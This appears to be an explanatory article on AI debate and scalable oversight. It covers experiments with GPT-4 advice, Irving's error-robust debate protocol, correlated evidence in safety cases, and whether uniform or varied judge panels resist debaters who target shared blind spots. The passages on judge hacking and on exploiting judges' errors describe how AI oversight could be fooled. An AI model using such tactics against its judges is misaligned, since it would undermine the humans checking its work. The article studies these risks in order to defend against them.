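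Recchia and colleagues don't report how often participants agreed with each other, but the spread of scores suggests that those in the group without the research questions tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If each participant had had a 74% chance of getting any question right, independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. If they had all accepted every answer from GPT-4, it would have been zero. In the other group, the standard deviation was 6 points.

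The research questions that GPT-4 suggested may have been too weak to help. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, an expert in the field reviewed its six suggestions and on average considered only 39% of them likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. In the first of two waves of participants, people who had the suggestions did slightly worse than those who didn't, perhaps because they followed the list mechanically instead of thinking about the answer.

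Neither experiment included a debate with several rounds. An opponent with a reason to look for evidence against GPT-4's answer might have found what the freelancers missed. However, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with advice from a leading model that could choose which answer to argue for. The consultants in most debate experiments are easier to beat because they have to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

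### A rule for errors in unknown places

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched one based on debate. In the underlying theory, debate is a shortcut for a much longer procedure, such as a large tree in which people answer every leaf question. The safety case therefore relies on the assumption that the full procedure would give a safe result, and whether it would depends on how good the human answers are.

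Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the sketch, identified systematic human error as one of its weak points and proposed a partial remedy. The long procedure can deal with random error by asking the same question many times. If most people get a question wrong, it has to reach its conclusion through other questions, but nobody knows in advance which ones to avoid. Irving assumes only that people aren't wrong too often:

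Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

Here H(x) is the human answer to x, μ describes how often each question comes up, and ε is the highest error rate the protocol must tolerate.

In this version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes, as long as the set has probability at most ε under μ.

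Suppose ε is 1% and people are wrong about 10,000 of a million equally common questions. If Alice's argument for a false statement relies on some of those errors, Bob can correct all 10,000 answers, and her argument fails. But he can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice can defend a true statement only if her argument still works whatever he changes. Irving showed that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for her statement that is robust to errors in an ε-fraction of the answers.

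The meaning of "1%" depends on which questions are counted. One option is to count the questions people normally receive, but trained debaters might ask quite different ones, all of which could fall within the 1% that people get wrong. The other option is to count the questions that come up at the ends of debates between trained debaters. A project can observe these, but it still has to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. The debaters may have favoured these questions because people get them wrong.

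Bob can't write down his set, because he would have to mark every question that might come up. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, named Cliff, at the start, as in cross-examination. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, Cliff says whether Bob may replace it, and is then reset so that earlier questions can't influence his later replies.

The project also asks Cliff about a random sample of questions from μ to check that he stays within the limit. If the limit is 1%, a copy within it would mark at most about 20 of 2,000 sampled questions, while a copy that marks 2% would mark about 40. Nobody has to answer the sampled questions, so the check needs no human judgement.

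Cliff still has to predict which human answers Bob will want to replace, and this could be very hard. Irving considered building the set gradually as the debate moves down the tree. But different branches can rely on the same human answer, and he didn't see how to divide the allowance between the branches. He also wasn't sure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

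### Can anyone measure the error rate?

Wei Dai asked how a project could choose ε by experiment when many of the questions it most needs people to answer have no known answers to check against. Irving replied that a project can sometimes estimate the error rate by spending more to get better answers, for example from a team of experts with plenty of time. Suppose such a team spends a week on each of 500 sampled questions and overturns ten of the usual answers. The error rate is then about 2%, plus any errors the experts share with everyone else, such as physicists' past belief in the aether.

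Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until debate stops making progress on the work the project needs done, then lower it slightly. He admitted this wasn't a great option but expected projects to set several safety parameters this way. It would give a project as much protection as it could have while still getting its work done, but it wouldn't show whether that protection was enough.

Wei Dai also worried that Alice would lose when she was right. He imagined replacing the human with a device that correctly reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that one particular program stops, and she can't prove it without the device. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to hers, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer and stay within his allowance. Likewise, if Bob may change 10,000 answers out of a million and only 50 of the questions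 concern passports, he can change all 50, and Alice can never show that Hugh's passport will arrive in time.

The choice of μ affects both objections. If the limit applies to all ordinary questions, Bob can easily overwrite the few that matter without exceeding it, and Alice can't defend even true statements about narrow subjects. If it applies only to the questions that arise in debates, Bob can overwrite fewer of the relevant ones. Alice then has a better chance, but the protocol relies on people being right about questions that trained debaters selected, which is the hardest assumption to justify.

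A few wrong answers would overturn some arguments more easily than others. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which captures how many separate ways a conclusion can be overturned by changing its supporting answers. If a conclusion needs all five of its supporting answers to be right, changing any one of them overturns it, and the measure is 5. If it needs only three of the five, overturning it takes three changes at once, and the measure is 5/3.

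An honest Alice can win under the paper's protocol if she finds a low-sensitivity way to split the problem. If the protocol allows a sensitivity of ρ at each step and the tree has d levels, it catches a wrong top-level answer with probability ρ⁻ᵈ. With three levels, that is 22% when ρ is 5/3 but less than 1% when ρ is 5, so sensitive arguments take far more computation to verify. The theorem doesn't cover judges' errors, but arguments that don't depend on any single answer should also be the most likely to survive Bob's changes.

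### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues consider conclusions that rest on a large body of evidence, such as the claim that a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. They imagine ten research papers that each support the claim. If each paper has an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in 10 million. But if they all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading could be at least one in 20.

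A reviewer could approve each paper for good reasons and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion. Papers can share a flaw because the same AI system wrote them or because they use the same methods, and their reviewers may share biases. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that may share errors like these. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose parts are easy to recombine.

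Bowkis and colleagues also consider better selection and training of judges, clearer interfaces and structured discussion. They conclude that these are probably not enough because human judgement has basic limits. In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error. They therefore doubt that alignment researchers can rely on later experiments to correct mistakes in time.

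### Uniform or varied judges?

Training judges to apply one standard removes random error, but it can also cause them all to consistently get the same questions wrong. Judges who differ in background and training are individually less reliable, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose five uniformly trained judges each make random errors on 2% of questions and share a blind spot that covers another 1%. Also suppose five varied judges each make random errors on 10% of questions, and each has a blind spot that covers 1% of questions and is unrelated to the others.

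| | Uniform judges | Varied judges |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree | 96% | 81% |
| One judge is right | 97% | 89% |
| The majority is right on ordinary questions | 99% | 99% |
| The majority is right when a debater has found one judge's blind spot | 0% | 94% |

The two panels are equally accurate on ordinary questions. A project that compared them by how often their members agree would choose the uniform panel, which gives the wrong verdict in every debate that reaches its members' shared blind spot.

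Debaters can exploit a panel of varied judges too. If a question falls in the blind spots of three of the five judges, the panel always gets it wrong. If their blind spots were unrelated, this would happen on about ten questions in a million, compared with 10,000 for the uniform panel. With seven judges, the expected number would be less than one. But people's blind spots are related, because they read the same newspapers and share many intuitions. If all the varied judges also shared a blind spot covering just 0.1% of questions, a debater could target 1,000 questions in a million, and adding more judges would not reduce that number.

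*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026). They show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk, and predict that larger juries won't help if the members share a bias. They also consider it crucial that judges are reliable on the worst claims a debater could lead them to, not just on average.

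Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their panel experiments measured only average performance, because the debaters argued for fixed statements and weren't trained against the judges. The experiments suggest, however, that a panel's variety affects which side gives way in a discussion. In panels of seven copies of one AI model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one. In mixed panels, they gave up wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones.

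Variety among workers lowers accuracy in recursive question-answering, where one person usually handles each step. Given the figures in the table, a tree of fifteen steps would produce the right answer 64% of the time with uniform workers and 18% of the time with varied ones. Putting a panel of five on every step would raise both figures to about 85%, but would take five times as many judgements. A panel of five is much more practical in a debate, where it rules on a single point.

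Checklists involve a similar trade-off. Liu and colleagues suggest asking debate judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, partly because such aids have reduced differences between judges in court. In their experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling all judges to look for physical evidence could help at first, but debaters would then gain by presenting any that seemed to favour them, and this could mislead every judge in the same way.

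A project can limit the damage by training two groups of judges separately and giving both the same debates. If each group is unanimous but the two reach opposite verdicts, at least one group shares an error that comparing its own judges would not have revealed. The project can also be selective about what it standardises. Ben and Carla need the same rule about how many travellers a price covers so that Ann can compare their figures. But they can look up prices on different websites, so that a mistake on one site won't affect both answers.
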